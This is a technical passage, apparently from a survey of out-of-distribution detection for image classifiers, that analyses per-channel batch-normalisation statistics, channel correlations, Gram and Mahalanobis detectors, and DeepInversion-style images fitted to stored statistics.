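Shifting or rotating a photograph also changes its pixel statistics very little. If a network uses circular padding and a stride of 1 throughout, shifting the image shifts every channel's activations by the same amount, so their means and variances stay exactly the same in every layer. A per-channel detector can therefore respond to a shift only through the effects of borders and larger strides.

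Rotating an image by 90 degrees preserves its pixel histogram but rotates its patch covariance. If horizontal neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 and vertical neighbours 0.93, the rotation raises the output variance of a horizontal difference filter from 0.10 to 0.14. The outputs of deeper filters that respond to upright objects may change more.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, tested several detectors on changes of this kind. Their own detector, also called TASTE, aims to respond only to shifts that affect the classifier's output. For an output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class, and a density $p$ of the training images, it computes

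$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

The term $\nabla\log p(x)$ is the direction in which the image would become more typical of the training data. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images, supplies an estimate of it. The term $\Delta f$ measures the curvature of $f$. Under mild conditions the expression averages exactly zero over the training distribution $p$. For a different distribution $q$, the average is

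$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

so a shift counts only as far as it moves images in directions in which $f$ changes.

Kozyra and Reinert first checked this in two dimensions. They trained a small network on standard Gaussian points to predict $x_2 - x_1$, then moved the test points a distance of 10 in various directions. Moving them along (1, 1) does not affect the correct answer, and TASTE barely changed. It changed most along (1, −1), where the prediction error was also largest. A score based on the density alone was nearly the same in all directions.

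They then shifted and rotated handwritten digits, after adding a border wide enough to keep every digit fully inside the image. Shifts changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the average TASTE score. Rotations lowered the accuracy and moved the score steadily away from zero. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish shifts from rotations.

The results were weaker on colour photographs. CIFAR-10-P consists of CIFAR-10 test images with small changes applied. Kozyra and Reinert note that its geometric changes often leave pixel statistics relatively unchanged. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18, with mild noise and images of house numbers for comparison.

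| Test images | Mahalanobis distance | TASTE | Highest class probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 57.6% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| Rotated | 61.1% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| Sheared | 58.8% | 65.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Tilted | 50.6% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 49.7% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| SVHN | 77.1% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

All four detectors are poor at catching the geometric changes. Mahalanobis distance, the only one that compares internal features with those of the training classes, does worst on every geometric change. The energy score does best, perhaps because rotating an object makes the classifier less confident but leaves the object's features within the usual range.

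Detection depends on the size of a change as well as its kind. The mild noise is almost undetectable, even though it alters pixel correlations. For the stronger Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10-C corruption benchmark, Mahalanobis distance reached 63.3% and the energy score 65.1%.

These figures are only indirect evidence about batch-normalisation detectors, because none of the detectors in the comparison uses stored statistics. The Mahalanobis detector scored 77.1% against SVHN, compared with 91.18% reported elsewhere for a detector of the same kind, so this implementation may be weak. Failing to flag a shifted car is arguably not an error, because its correct label hasn't changed.

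### Images optimised to fit the stored statistics

Someone who has the network can adjust an image's pixels until its channel means and variances match the stored ones in every layer. The absolute difference of means, the squared standardised difference and the divergence are then all zero, their lowest possible value, whatever the image shows.

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, developed DeepInversion, a practical way to do this. Its objective, like the one Chen and colleagues used to make artificial class images, combines a class term with the distances from the stored means and variances. It also penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues started from Gaussian noise and optimised each batch of 256 images for 2,000 updates.

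They wanted to train new networks without the original data, and did not test OOD detectors. They trained a "student" network using only the artificial images and the original "teacher" network's outputs for them, and measured success by the student's accuracy on real images. A student can do well only if the artificial images contain features that also matter in real ones. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

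| Terms used to make the images | VGG-11 teaching VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaching ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| Class and pixel penalties | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Class, pixel penalties and stored statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| (Accuracy of the teacher) | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The pixel penalties make the images smoother, as photographs are, but the students still misclassify most real images. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Adding the stored batch-normalisation statistics raises the students' accuracy by 44 to 61 percentage points, so these statistics evidently capture far more about the training images than smoothness does.

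Because of the class term, the network assigns even the noise-like images in Yin and colleagues' examples to the intended classes. A detector that uses the highest class probability may therefore accept an artificial image as readily as a detector that uses stored statistics.

Images are more likely to be able to match the stored statistics closely when they have more pixel values than there are statistics to match. A ResNet-34 stores about 17,000 means and variances. One CIFAR image has only 3,072 pixel values, so it probably can't match them all exactly. A batch of 256 CIFAR images has 786,432 pixel values, about 46 for each stored statistic, and a single ImageNet-sized image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. These counts are only a rough guide, because the channel statistics are complicated functions of the pixels.

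DeepInversion matches the statistics of a whole batch, so single images in the batch can still deviate from them. Normal images deviate too, so a deviation does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, and a perfect match would be suspicious. Suppose there are 500 independent channels, each with a stored variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from variation between image means. If image means are Gaussian, a normal image's score, the sum of its squared standardised differences from the stored means, is 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A perfect match scores 0, almost 16 standard deviations below average. Real channels are correlated, which would shrink this gap, but a detector could still flag scores that are too low as well as too high. An attacker who knew this could aim for a typical score instead of the lowest one.

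### What the matched images look like to other measurements

Some layers contribute more than others to the success of such images. In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time, using ResNet and vision transformer teachers trained on CIFAR-10. The transformer stores no such statistics, so they computed equivalent means and variances from its activations. Matching a shallow block improved the students only slightly compared with using no statistics, while matching only the deepest block gave nearly the same accuracy as matching every block.

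He and colleagues also plotted the channel means and standard deviations of single images in a ResNet-34. The classes overlapped in shallow blocks but formed separate clusters in deep blocks. They conclude that the useful information lies in the deep statistics and that texture constraints from shallow blocks are largely redundant.

That conclusion is about training students and doesn't carry over directly to detection. An image that matches the training statistics only in the deepest block can still have unusual first-layer variances, which a detector that uses all layers could catch. An image must also match the shallow-layer statistics to evade such a detector, including those that don't help train a student.

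The separate clusters also explain why images that match deep statistics very closely can mix several classes. The stored values are averages over all classes and need not be typical of any one class. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025), a paper on generating training images from a trained network, reports that matching the statistics of the whole dataset often produces such mixtures. A blend of cat and dog can therefore get a lower anomaly score than a real photograph of either. A detector that compares an image with its predicted class has a better chance of catching the blend.

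Detectors that use other measurements may also fail to classify the artificial images as normal. Chen and colleagues gave three existing detectors artificial images in place of the real training data and tested them on resized TinyImageNet, resized LSUN and SVHN. Two detectors that fine-tune the network had average AUROCs of 46.1% and 65.4%, and the Gram detector had 87.1%. Their own detector, designed for such images, reached 98.9%.

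They blame the poor results on a distribution shift between artificial and real images. If they are right, images can fit the stored statistics well and still differ from real images in properties that other detectors depend on. But the comparison doesn't include the same three detectors with real training images, so it is unclear how much of their weakness comes from the artificial images.

### A limit on any single score

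An image that matches all stored statistics evades one family of scores. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a more general result about detectors that reduce an image to one number. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $\phi$ any measurable function from images to numbers. Suppose the score does not determine the image for a range of scores that occurs with positive probability. Then there are two different distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, both different from $P$, whose scores have the same distribution as those of $P$. A test that uses only the score flags images from $P$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ equally often, and it can't distinguish $Q_1$ from $Q_2$.

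The proof moves probability between images with the same score. Suppose the training distribution $P$ consists of four equally likely images, where A and B score 1 and C and D score 2. Let $Q_1$ give A a probability of 0.35 and B 0.15, let $Q_2$ swap those two values, and leave C and D at 0.25 in both. The three distributions differ, but in each, an image is equally likely to score 1 or 2. A 2021 proof showed that one such alternative to $P$ exists, and Jaziri and colleagues extend it to two.

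The theorem shows only that undetectable distributions exist, not that they include new classes or any other realistic shift. The distributions in the proof contain only images that could have come from the training distribution, in different proportions. They would not count as OOD under the strict definition in the OpenOOD benchmark, which requires almost all of the new distribution to lie where the training distribution has almost no probability. Images optimised to fit the stored statistics are a more practical concern because they can lie well outside the training data.

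Jaziri and colleagues use the theorem to argue for detectors that output several numbers, so that an operator can learn what kind of shift occurred. In their supporting experiments, with CIFAR-10 as the training data, scores from several detectors separated normal from OOD images well, but the scores for different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily. Flipped photographs, which have the same pixel histogram as the originals, scored closer to normal images than butterflies and handwritten digits did.

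Recording more statistics does not remove the theoretical limit. The proof also holds if $\phi$ returns a list, as long as different images can share the same list. A detector that records the mean and variance of all 4,800 channels of a ResNet-18 therefore has undetectable alternatives too. Each additional measurement can still rule out some images that matched on all the others, unless the others already determine its value.

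## What correlation between channels hides and reveals

The channels of a trained network rarely vary independently, but batch normalisation stores only a mean and a variance for each. As a result, a per-channel detector lacks information that would separate some data sets, gives equal scores to shifts that are not equally unusual, and produces a total score that varies more on normal images than it would if the channels were independent.

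### Why channels correlate

Neighbouring filters often share pixels. For example, one filter might add the first two pixels in a row of three, and another might add the last two. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring pixels and 0.8 between the outer two, each output has a variance of 3.8 in units of the pixel variance, and their covariance is 3.6, so their correlation is 0.95. If the pixels were independent noise, the shared pixel alone would give a correlation of 0.5.

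Channels can also correlate because they respond to the same cause in the image. A car tends to activate both a wheel channel and a windscreen channel. Higher contrast raises the average output of every edge filter after the nonlinearity, even if the filters' outputs are uncorrelated at any single position.

Two channels' correlation over individual positions can differ from their correlation over image averages. A channel that responds to sky and one that responds to grass are rarely high at the same position, so their correlation over positions is negative. But outdoor photographs often contain both, so the channels' image averages can be positively correlated.

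Batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations between channels. It shifts and rescales each channel by constants, which can change the sign of a correlation coefficient but not its size. In *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) give the example of two almost perfectly correlated channels, whose values still lie close to a straight line after batch normalisation. The learned scales don't remove the correlations either, since they only multiply the covariance between channels $i$ and $j$ by $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ (*Channel Equilibrium Networks for Learning Deep Representation*, 2020). *Separating the Effects of Batch Normalization on CNN Training Speed and Stability* (2020) calls the method "pseudo-whitening", in contrast to full whitening, which would give all channels zero mean, equal variance and no correlation.

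The stored variances are the diagonal of each layer's covariance matrix. Huang and colleagues' alternative also uses the rest of the matrix $\Sigma$. It computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

and keeps a running average of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ for test time. A network trained this way would store information about correlations, and the squared length of $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ would be roughly a squared Mahalanobis distance. But to work with ordinary batch sizes, the method whitens channels in small groups and ignores correlations between groups.

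### Data sets that differ only in their correlations

Suppose two channels are each +1 or −1 equally often. In the training data they always have the same sign, and in a new data set they always have opposite signs. Each channel has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same histogram in both data sets, so a detector that compares one channel at a time finds no difference, however many images it has. The product of the two channels distinguishes the data sets because it is always +1 in the training data and always −1 in the new data.

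Scoring single images doesn't solve the problem. A score that adds up one term per channel has the same average on both data sets, because that average depends only on each channel's own distribution. With squared deviations, every image in this example scores 2.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulated a larger case with 2,000 features, each with a variance of 1. The OOD points had a mean 8 units from the in-distribution mean. When all features were uncorrelated, the difference between the two groups' average Mahalanobis distances gave a t statistic of 95. When 1,000 of the in-distribution features had correlations of 0.5 and the OOD features had none, the t statistic rose to 1,278.

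Most of that rise comes from the difference in correlation. With correlations of 0.5, the 1,000 features vary strongly in one common direction and have a variance of only 0.5 in the other 999. OOD points have a variance of 1 in those directions, twice the in-distribution variance. Without any shift in the mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance would average 2,000 for in-distribution points and about 2,998 for OOD points. The shift adds at most 128. The sum of the features' squared deviations would average 2,000 for both groups if the means were equal.

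The next layer can recover some of the missing information. In the two-channel example, the nonlinearity turns −1 into 0. A filter that adds the two channels then outputs 0 or 2 on the training data, with a variance of 1, and always 1 on the new data, with a variance of 0. The new data can therefore be detected by comparing its variance with the one stored in the next layer.

The next layer's stored variances can reveal correlation between channels only if that layer has a suitable filter. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, a one-position filter with weights $\mathbf{w}$ has an output variance of $\mathbf{w}^{\top}C\,\mathbf{w}$, so each stored variance gives one linear equation for the entries of $C$. For 64 channels, $C$ has 2,080 distinct entries, but a next layer with 64 such filters gives only 64 equations. Filters that span several positions add more unknowns,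 because their output variances also depend on covariances between positions.

### Shifts that follow or break the usual pattern

A shift $\boldsymbol\delta$ from the mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta$. For two channels with variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and shifts $a$ and $b$, this is

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

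If $\rho$ is 0, the formula reduces to $a^2+b^2$, the per-channel sum of squares.

Now suppose the correlation is 0.9. The table compares two shifts with the same sum of squares. The AUROCs are calculated assuming that normal and OOD images both have Gaussian channel values with this covariance and differ only in their means.

| Shift | Sum of squares | Squared Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, sum of squares | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
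|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 61% | 86% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.26 | 54% | 53% |

On normal images, the two channels usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies little. The difference has a variance of 0.2, and the shift (0.5, −0.5) changes it by 1, or 2.2 standard deviations. The sum has a variance of 3.8, and the shift (0.5, 0.5) also changes it by 1, but this is only 0.5 standard deviations. Using the full covariance matrix therefore raises sensitivity to shifts that break the usual pattern and lowers sensitivity to shifts that follow it.

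Correlations between channels can help detect some new classes. Suppose two channels are both about −1 on cats and +1 on dogs, with an independent standard deviation of 0.2 in each class. Across both classes, their correlation is 0.96. An image with +1 in one channel and −1 in the other combines a dog-like feature with a cat-like one. Its per-channel sum of squares is 1.92, the same as for a typical cat or dog, but its squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 50, compared with an average of 2 for cats and dogs. Foxes that average 0 in both channels still score close to 0 on either measure, so correlations don't help detect them.

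### How correlation makes the total noisier

For Gaussian channels with variance 1, the squared deviations of channels $i$ and $j$ have a covariance of $2\rho_{ij}^2$. The variance of the total over all channels is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big) = 2\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2 .$$

With 64 channels and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the sum of squared correlations is $64 + 64\cdot 63\cdot 0.09 \approx 427$. The total still averages 64 on normal images, but its standard deviation is 29.2, compared with 11.3 for independent channels. Relative to its average, it varies as much as a total over $64^2/427 \approx 10$ independent channels.

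Adding more channels hardly helps, because with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the effective number of channels can't exceed $1/\rho^2$, which is about 11 for a correlation of 0.3. The signs of the correlations don't matter, because the formula squares each correlation.

The next table shows how this affects a shift of half a standard deviation in each of the 64 channels. It assumes Gaussian values and an exactly known covariance matrix, though that matrix is hard to estimate in practice.

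| Correlation | Shift | AUROC, sum of squares | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 up or down in each channel | 81% | 81% |
| 0.3 | All channels up by 0.5 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.3 | Half up by 0.5, half down by 0.5 | 72% | 89% |

Correlation between channels makes shifts harder to detect with the sum of squares, whether the channels all rise together or move in opposite directions. Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting opposite movements, but it almost completely misses the shift in which all channels rise together. This is a problem if OOD images differ from normal ones mainly because some ordinary variation, such as contrast, is unusually strong.

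The earlier calculation for a whole ResNet-18 assumed independent channels. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in all 4,800 channels raised the total by 432, which was 4.4 times its standard deviation. If the root-mean-square correlation between channels is 0.1, the total's standard deviation rises from 98 to 686, and the same increase is only 0.63 standard deviations. Far shifts are still easy to detect in practice, so they presumably move many channels by more than 0.3 standard deviations or break the usual correlations.

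### Why Simes beats Fisher within a layer

MaSF combines p-values instead of squared deviations, but correlation between channels causes a similar problem. Haroush and colleagues gave two explanations for why the Simes rule beats Fisher's within a layer: the channels are strongly correlated, and only a few of them carry the evidence.

Correlation between channels can make Fisher's rule less sensitive to a single unusual channel. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, one with a p-value of 0.0001 and the rest unremarkable. Fisher's total averages 128 on normal images, and the unusual channel raises it by about 16. If the channels are independent, that is one standard deviation. With correlations of 0.3, the total's standard deviation is about 2.5 times as large, so the same rise is only 0.4 standard deviations. The Simes rule gives a combined p-value of $64 \times 0.0001 = 0.0064$ in both cases.

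In this example the evidence is also sparse, so the two explanations are compatible. But the experiment with random subsets of channels counts against sparse evidence, because MaSF's detection rate was 94.5% with a twentieth of the channels, compared with 96.4% with all of them.

Strong correlation between channels would produce this result. At a correlation of 0.3, a layer of 512 channels has an effective number of 10.9. Keeping 26 of them, about a twentieth, lowers that number only to 8.0. But the experiment doesn't measure the correlations, and most of its test cases are far shifts, which are easy to detect. For those, a small share of the channels might be enough even if the channels were independent.

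MaSF's way of recording p-values may also favour Simes a little. Haroush and colleagues' implementation stores percentiles in steps of ten points through the middle of each distribution and more finely in the tails. The Simes rule can depend on just one or a few extreme values, while Fisher's rule also depends on accurate values for channels that are only slightly unusual.

### Correlation between layers

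Across layers, Fisher instead beat Simes in all four comparisons. Yet Haroush and colleagues also found strong correlations between the p-values of consecutive layers and of layers joined by skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers after it. The correlations tended to be stronger near the end of the network. In ResNet-34 they faded quickly with distance, but in DenseNet even distant layers were correlated. The pattern seemed to depend more on the network than on the data set.

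Fisher's rule can still work well if a shift affects every layer. In the earlier 35-layer example, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of terms in Fisher's sum would raise the total's standard deviation on normal images from 11.8 to 39.6. A single layer with a p-value of 0.0001 would then raise the total by only 0.4 standard deviations. But if a far shift raises every layer's average term from 2 to 6, the total rises by 140, or 3.5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

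Haroush and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of correlation. They grouped weakly correlated layers together, applied Fisher's rule within each group, and combined the groups with Simes' rule. This improved detection only slightly. They suggest random sampling or whitening as other ways to make the total less variable.

### The link to image style

Research on image style also uses channel statistics, and it gives some idea of what they measure. Gatys and colleagues introduced Gram matrices as a description of texture in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). For a layer with $p$ positions, let $F_{ik}$ be the value of channel $i$ at position $k$. The Gram matrix is

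$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{p} F_{ik}F_{jk} = p\,(C_{ij} + m_i m_j),$$

where $m_i$ is the channel's mean over positions and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance over positions. The matrix depends on which channels are active together but not on where. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes it in the same way, as a summary of correlations that discards spatial information. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, later used it to build the Gram detector.

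Style transfer gives a photograph the look of a chosen painting. The standard method optimises an image so that its activations in one layer match the photograph's and its Gram matrices in several layers match the painting's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a known distance between distributions that compares the averages of a set of features over two samples. Here each position in the image is one sample point and the features are all the products of two channel activations, so their averages are the entries of the Gram matrix divided by the number of positions, $p$.

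They then replaced the Gram matrices with simpler statistics. One version of the style term used only the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of each of the $n$ channels:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(m_i - m_i')^2 + (s_i - s_i')^2\Big],$$

where the primed values come from the painting. Another used a linear kernel, which amounts to matching the channel means alone. Both transferred style well, and Li and colleagues concluded that style transfer doesn't require products of channels. The results were not identical, however. In the top layers, for example, matching means gave textures with thick strokes, while matching Gram matrices gave finer ones.

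If channel means and variances are enough to describe an image's style, a detector that compares them may respond more to texture than to content. That fits the results on far and near shifts. It also suggests that measuring correlations may not be enough to detect new classes. *Inferring low-dimensional microstructure representations using convolutional neural networks* (2016) says that Gram matrices contain much richer information than mean activations, but they still do not capture how the parts of an object are arranged.

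The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Li and colleagues used one network, VGG-19, matched one image at a time and judged the results by eye. They showed that the statistics contain enough information to transfer style, but not that they lack information about content. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that other researchers had used the same general strategy of discarding positions to improve object recognition. DeepInversion also suggests that the statistics carry information about content, because networks trained on images that matched the stored statistics learned to classify most real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Haroush and colleagues question the link to style because they found that a simplified Gram detector worked slightly better with channel maxima in place of Gram matrices.

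The meaning of "texture" also changes with depth. Li and colleagues found that higher layers captured larger textures, because each value there depends on a larger part of the image. At that scale, a repeated element can be a whole wheel or an eye, and a change in how often it appears may well mean the image shows a different kind of object.

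## Detectors that measure channel correlation

Two well-known detectors use information about pairs of channels. The Mahalanobis detector estimates how a layer's channel means vary together across training images, and the Gram detector multiplies channels together within each image. Both do well on far shifts, but correlation may not be the reason, because they also compare an image with individual classes and use measurements that batch normalisation doesn't store.

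### The Mahalanobis detector

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced this detector in *A simple unified framework for detecting out-of-distribution samples and adversarial attacks* (2018). As Haroush and colleagues describe it, the method first averages each channel of a layer $l$ over positions, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi_l(x)$ with one entry per channel. From $N$ training images, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, it computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

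$$\mu_{l,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi_l(x_i), \qquad \Sigma_l = \frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi_l(x_i)-\mu_{l,c}\big)\big(\phi_l(x_i)-\mu_{l,c}\big)^{\top}.$$

A new image's score in a layer is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the final score is a weighted sum over layers:

$$M_l(x) = \min_c\,\big(\phi_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(\phi_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big), \qquad M(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l M_l(x).$$

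A logistic regression on a small sample of OOD images sets the weights $\alpha_l$. If no such images are available, adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) can take their place. Before scoring each test image, the full method also changes it slightly to bring it closer to a known class. This change requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network.

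The covariance matrix describes variation around the class means, so the class means can contribute a lot to detection even when the covariances are zero. In the earlier example, two channels average −1 on cats and +1 on dogs, and they vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 0.2. The within-class covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, with 0.04 for each channel. Foxes that average 0 in both channels have a squared distance of $1/0.04 + 1/0.04 = 50$ from either class, compared with an average of 2 for normal images. The pooled statistics missed these foxes completely, but class means and variances are enough to detect them without using correlation.

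Detection rates also depend on how the layer weights are tuned. Sastry and Oore list results for their detector when it is tuned on real OOD images from each test set. These results average 94.2% detection at 5% false alarms over the 18 cases on which Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF, their own detector built from per-channel p-values. Haroush and colleagues report an average of 86.1% for Sastry and Oore's detector when it is tuned on adversarial examples instead. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the rate drops from 91.9% to 41.9%. An operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD images to expect should plan for the lower figures.

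### The Gram detector

Sastry and Oore wanted a detector that needs no OOD images at all. Their detector extends the Gram matrix used for style transfer by raising the channel values to higher powers. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$, the entry of order $r$ for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G^{(r)}_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k (F_{ik}F_{jk})^r\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad r = 1,\dots,10.$$

Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. Suppose two channels have a product of 1 at all 64 positions of an 8 by 8 grid, and an unfamiliar image raises the product at one position to 9. The order-1 entry rises from 64 to 72, or 12.5%, while the order-10 entry rises from 1.5 to 9.0. For channels without negative values, entries approach the largest product at any position as the order increases. The diagonal entries, where $i = j$, therefore approach the square of the channel's maximum.

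For every entry, the detector records the smallest and largest value among training images that the network assigns to each class. A new value $v$ inside the range for the predicted class contributes nothing. Outside it, the contribution is the relative overshoot:

$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & v > \max. \end{cases}$$

If the range is 2 to 5, a value of 6 contributes 0.2. The detector adds up the contributions in each layer to get $\delta_l(x)$, divides by the average layer total for held-out normal images, and sums over layers:

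$$\Delta(x) = \sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}}[\delta_l]}.$$

The division stops layers with many channels from dominating the score.

The next table compares the two detectors using Sastry and Oore's figures. Each cell gives the Mahalanobis detection rate, then the Gram detection rate, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Only the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on OOD images from the test collection.

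| Network and training set | SVHN | LSUN, resized | LSUN, cropped | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 97.6% | 98.8% / 99.6% | 81.3% / 89.8% | 41.6% / 32.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% / 96.1% | 97.2% / 99.5% | 48.2% / 88.4% | 14.5% / 26.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% / 80.8% | 90.9% / 96.6% | 64.8% / 64.8% | 20.2% / 12.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% / 89.3% | 91.4% / 97.2% | 42.1% / 65.5% | 7.7% / 10.6% |

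The Gram detector does better than the Mahalanobis detector in most far-shift cases, without tuning on OOD images. Both are weak on near shifts. The Gram detector detects fewer OOD images than the network's highest class probability does in all four near-shift cases, and the Mahalanobis detector detects fewer with both DenseNets. The Gram detector's near-shift AUROCs are 79.0% and 72.0% for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 67.9% and 64.2% for those trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector reached only 58.5% with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, even when tuned on some of the OOD images.

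Sastry and Oore say that their method does not work well on near shifts. They describe the range check as a weak approximation to the true probability density, adequate for distant images but too coarse for similar ones. An image of a fox whose values all lie within the range for dogs gets a score of zero, however unusual the combination of values is. In their tests of single blocks of layers, early blocks detected OOD images better than late ones, and the difference was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Higher orders helped in 24 of 28 cases but lowered the detection rate for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with both networks, a drop they could not explain.

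The layer normalisation may also make detection worse on this task. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, leaving it out raised the detection rate on CIFAR-100 images from 32.8% to 42.2%. Without the normalisation, layers with more channels, which lie deeper in this network, have more influence, so the gain is consistent with the earlier argument about dilution by early channels. On far shifts, however, leaving it out lowered the average over 24 cases from 95.7% to 90.4%.

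Combining the detector with a confidence score avoids some of this trade-off. Sastry and Oore took a network trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, rescaled the Gram score and subtracted the highest class probability. On CIFAR-100 images, the Gram score alone detected 38.9%, the class probability 73.9% and the combination 72.9%. On images of house numbers, the combination detected 99.3%, slightly more than either score alone.

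### Do the pairs of channels matter?

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix depends on only one channel, so a detector restricted to the diagonal is a per-channel detector. At order 1, a diagonal entry is the number of positions multiplied by $m^2 + s^2$, where $m$ and $s$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the image. Sastry and Oore tested this version and one that uses only the off-diagonal entries. They also replaced the range check with the squared deviation from the class mean, divided by the variance. The table gives average detection rates over 24 cases, which exclude the two CIFAR-against-CIFAR tests.

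| Entries used | Range check | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Off-diagonal only | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| All | 95.7% | 89.9% |

With the range check, including pairs of channels raises the average by 0.3 percentage points. Pairs also make little difference on near shifts. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, the detection rate was 33.3% with the diagonal alone and 32.8% with the full matrix. Pairs help more with the mean and variance, sometimes much more. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on resized TinyImageNet, the detection rate was 68.0% with the diagonal and 84.2% with the off-diagonal entries.

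This is the cleanest available test of correlation because the powers, layers and scoring rule stay the same. It shows that correlations between channels add little to a detector that already has a detailed record of each channel. A mean and a variance per channel might not do as well, because the diagonal has values at ten orders, the highest of which are close to the squared maximum, and the range check uses limits recorded separately for each class.

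The published results do not use every pair separately either. To save time and memory, Sastry and Oore add up each row of the matrix and record a range for each sum. They found differences of less than 0.5% from the version with all entries. At order 1, the row sum for channel $i$ is

$$\sum_j G^{(1)}_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}\Big(\sum_j F_{jk}\Big),$$

so it measures whether the channel is active at positions where the layer as a whole is active. That is still information about correlation, but it no longer identifies the partner. Suppose channels 1 and 2 are always active at one position and channels 3 and 4 at another. If a new image pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, with the same strengths, every row sum stays the same. The small difference in detection rates means that the benchmark images rarely depend on such a change of partners. It doesn't mean that co-activation is irrelevant.

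Haroush and colleagues removed the channel pairs in a different way. They first rebuilt the detector within their own framework, using row sums of order 1, limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the extremes, and Fisher's rule to combine layers. This version caught 89.3% of OOD images on average over their 18 cases. When they replaced the row sums with each channel's spatial maximum, the average rose to 91.7%. Without the deviation from the recorded range, the row sums caught only 54.6% on average, and less than 1% on house numbers, which is worse than flagging images at random. Haroush and colleagues conclude that the deviation function may matter more than the Gram matrix.

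The average does not show how much the maximum and the row sums differ in individual cases. The maximum was better in 12 cases and the row sums in six, sometimes by a wide margin, so the two summaries evidently respond to different changes. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, the maximum scored 97.0% and the row sums 80.0%. For a ResNet trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the row sums scored 95.8% and the maximum 82.2%.

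Replacing row sums with maxima tests correlation less directly than the diagonal experiment does, because a maximum both ignores other channels and is more sensitive than a row sum to local anomalies. The experiment also leaves out orders 2 to 10, so it doesn't show that maxima could replace the whole Gram detector, which averaged 94.9% on the same cases. It doesn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 either.

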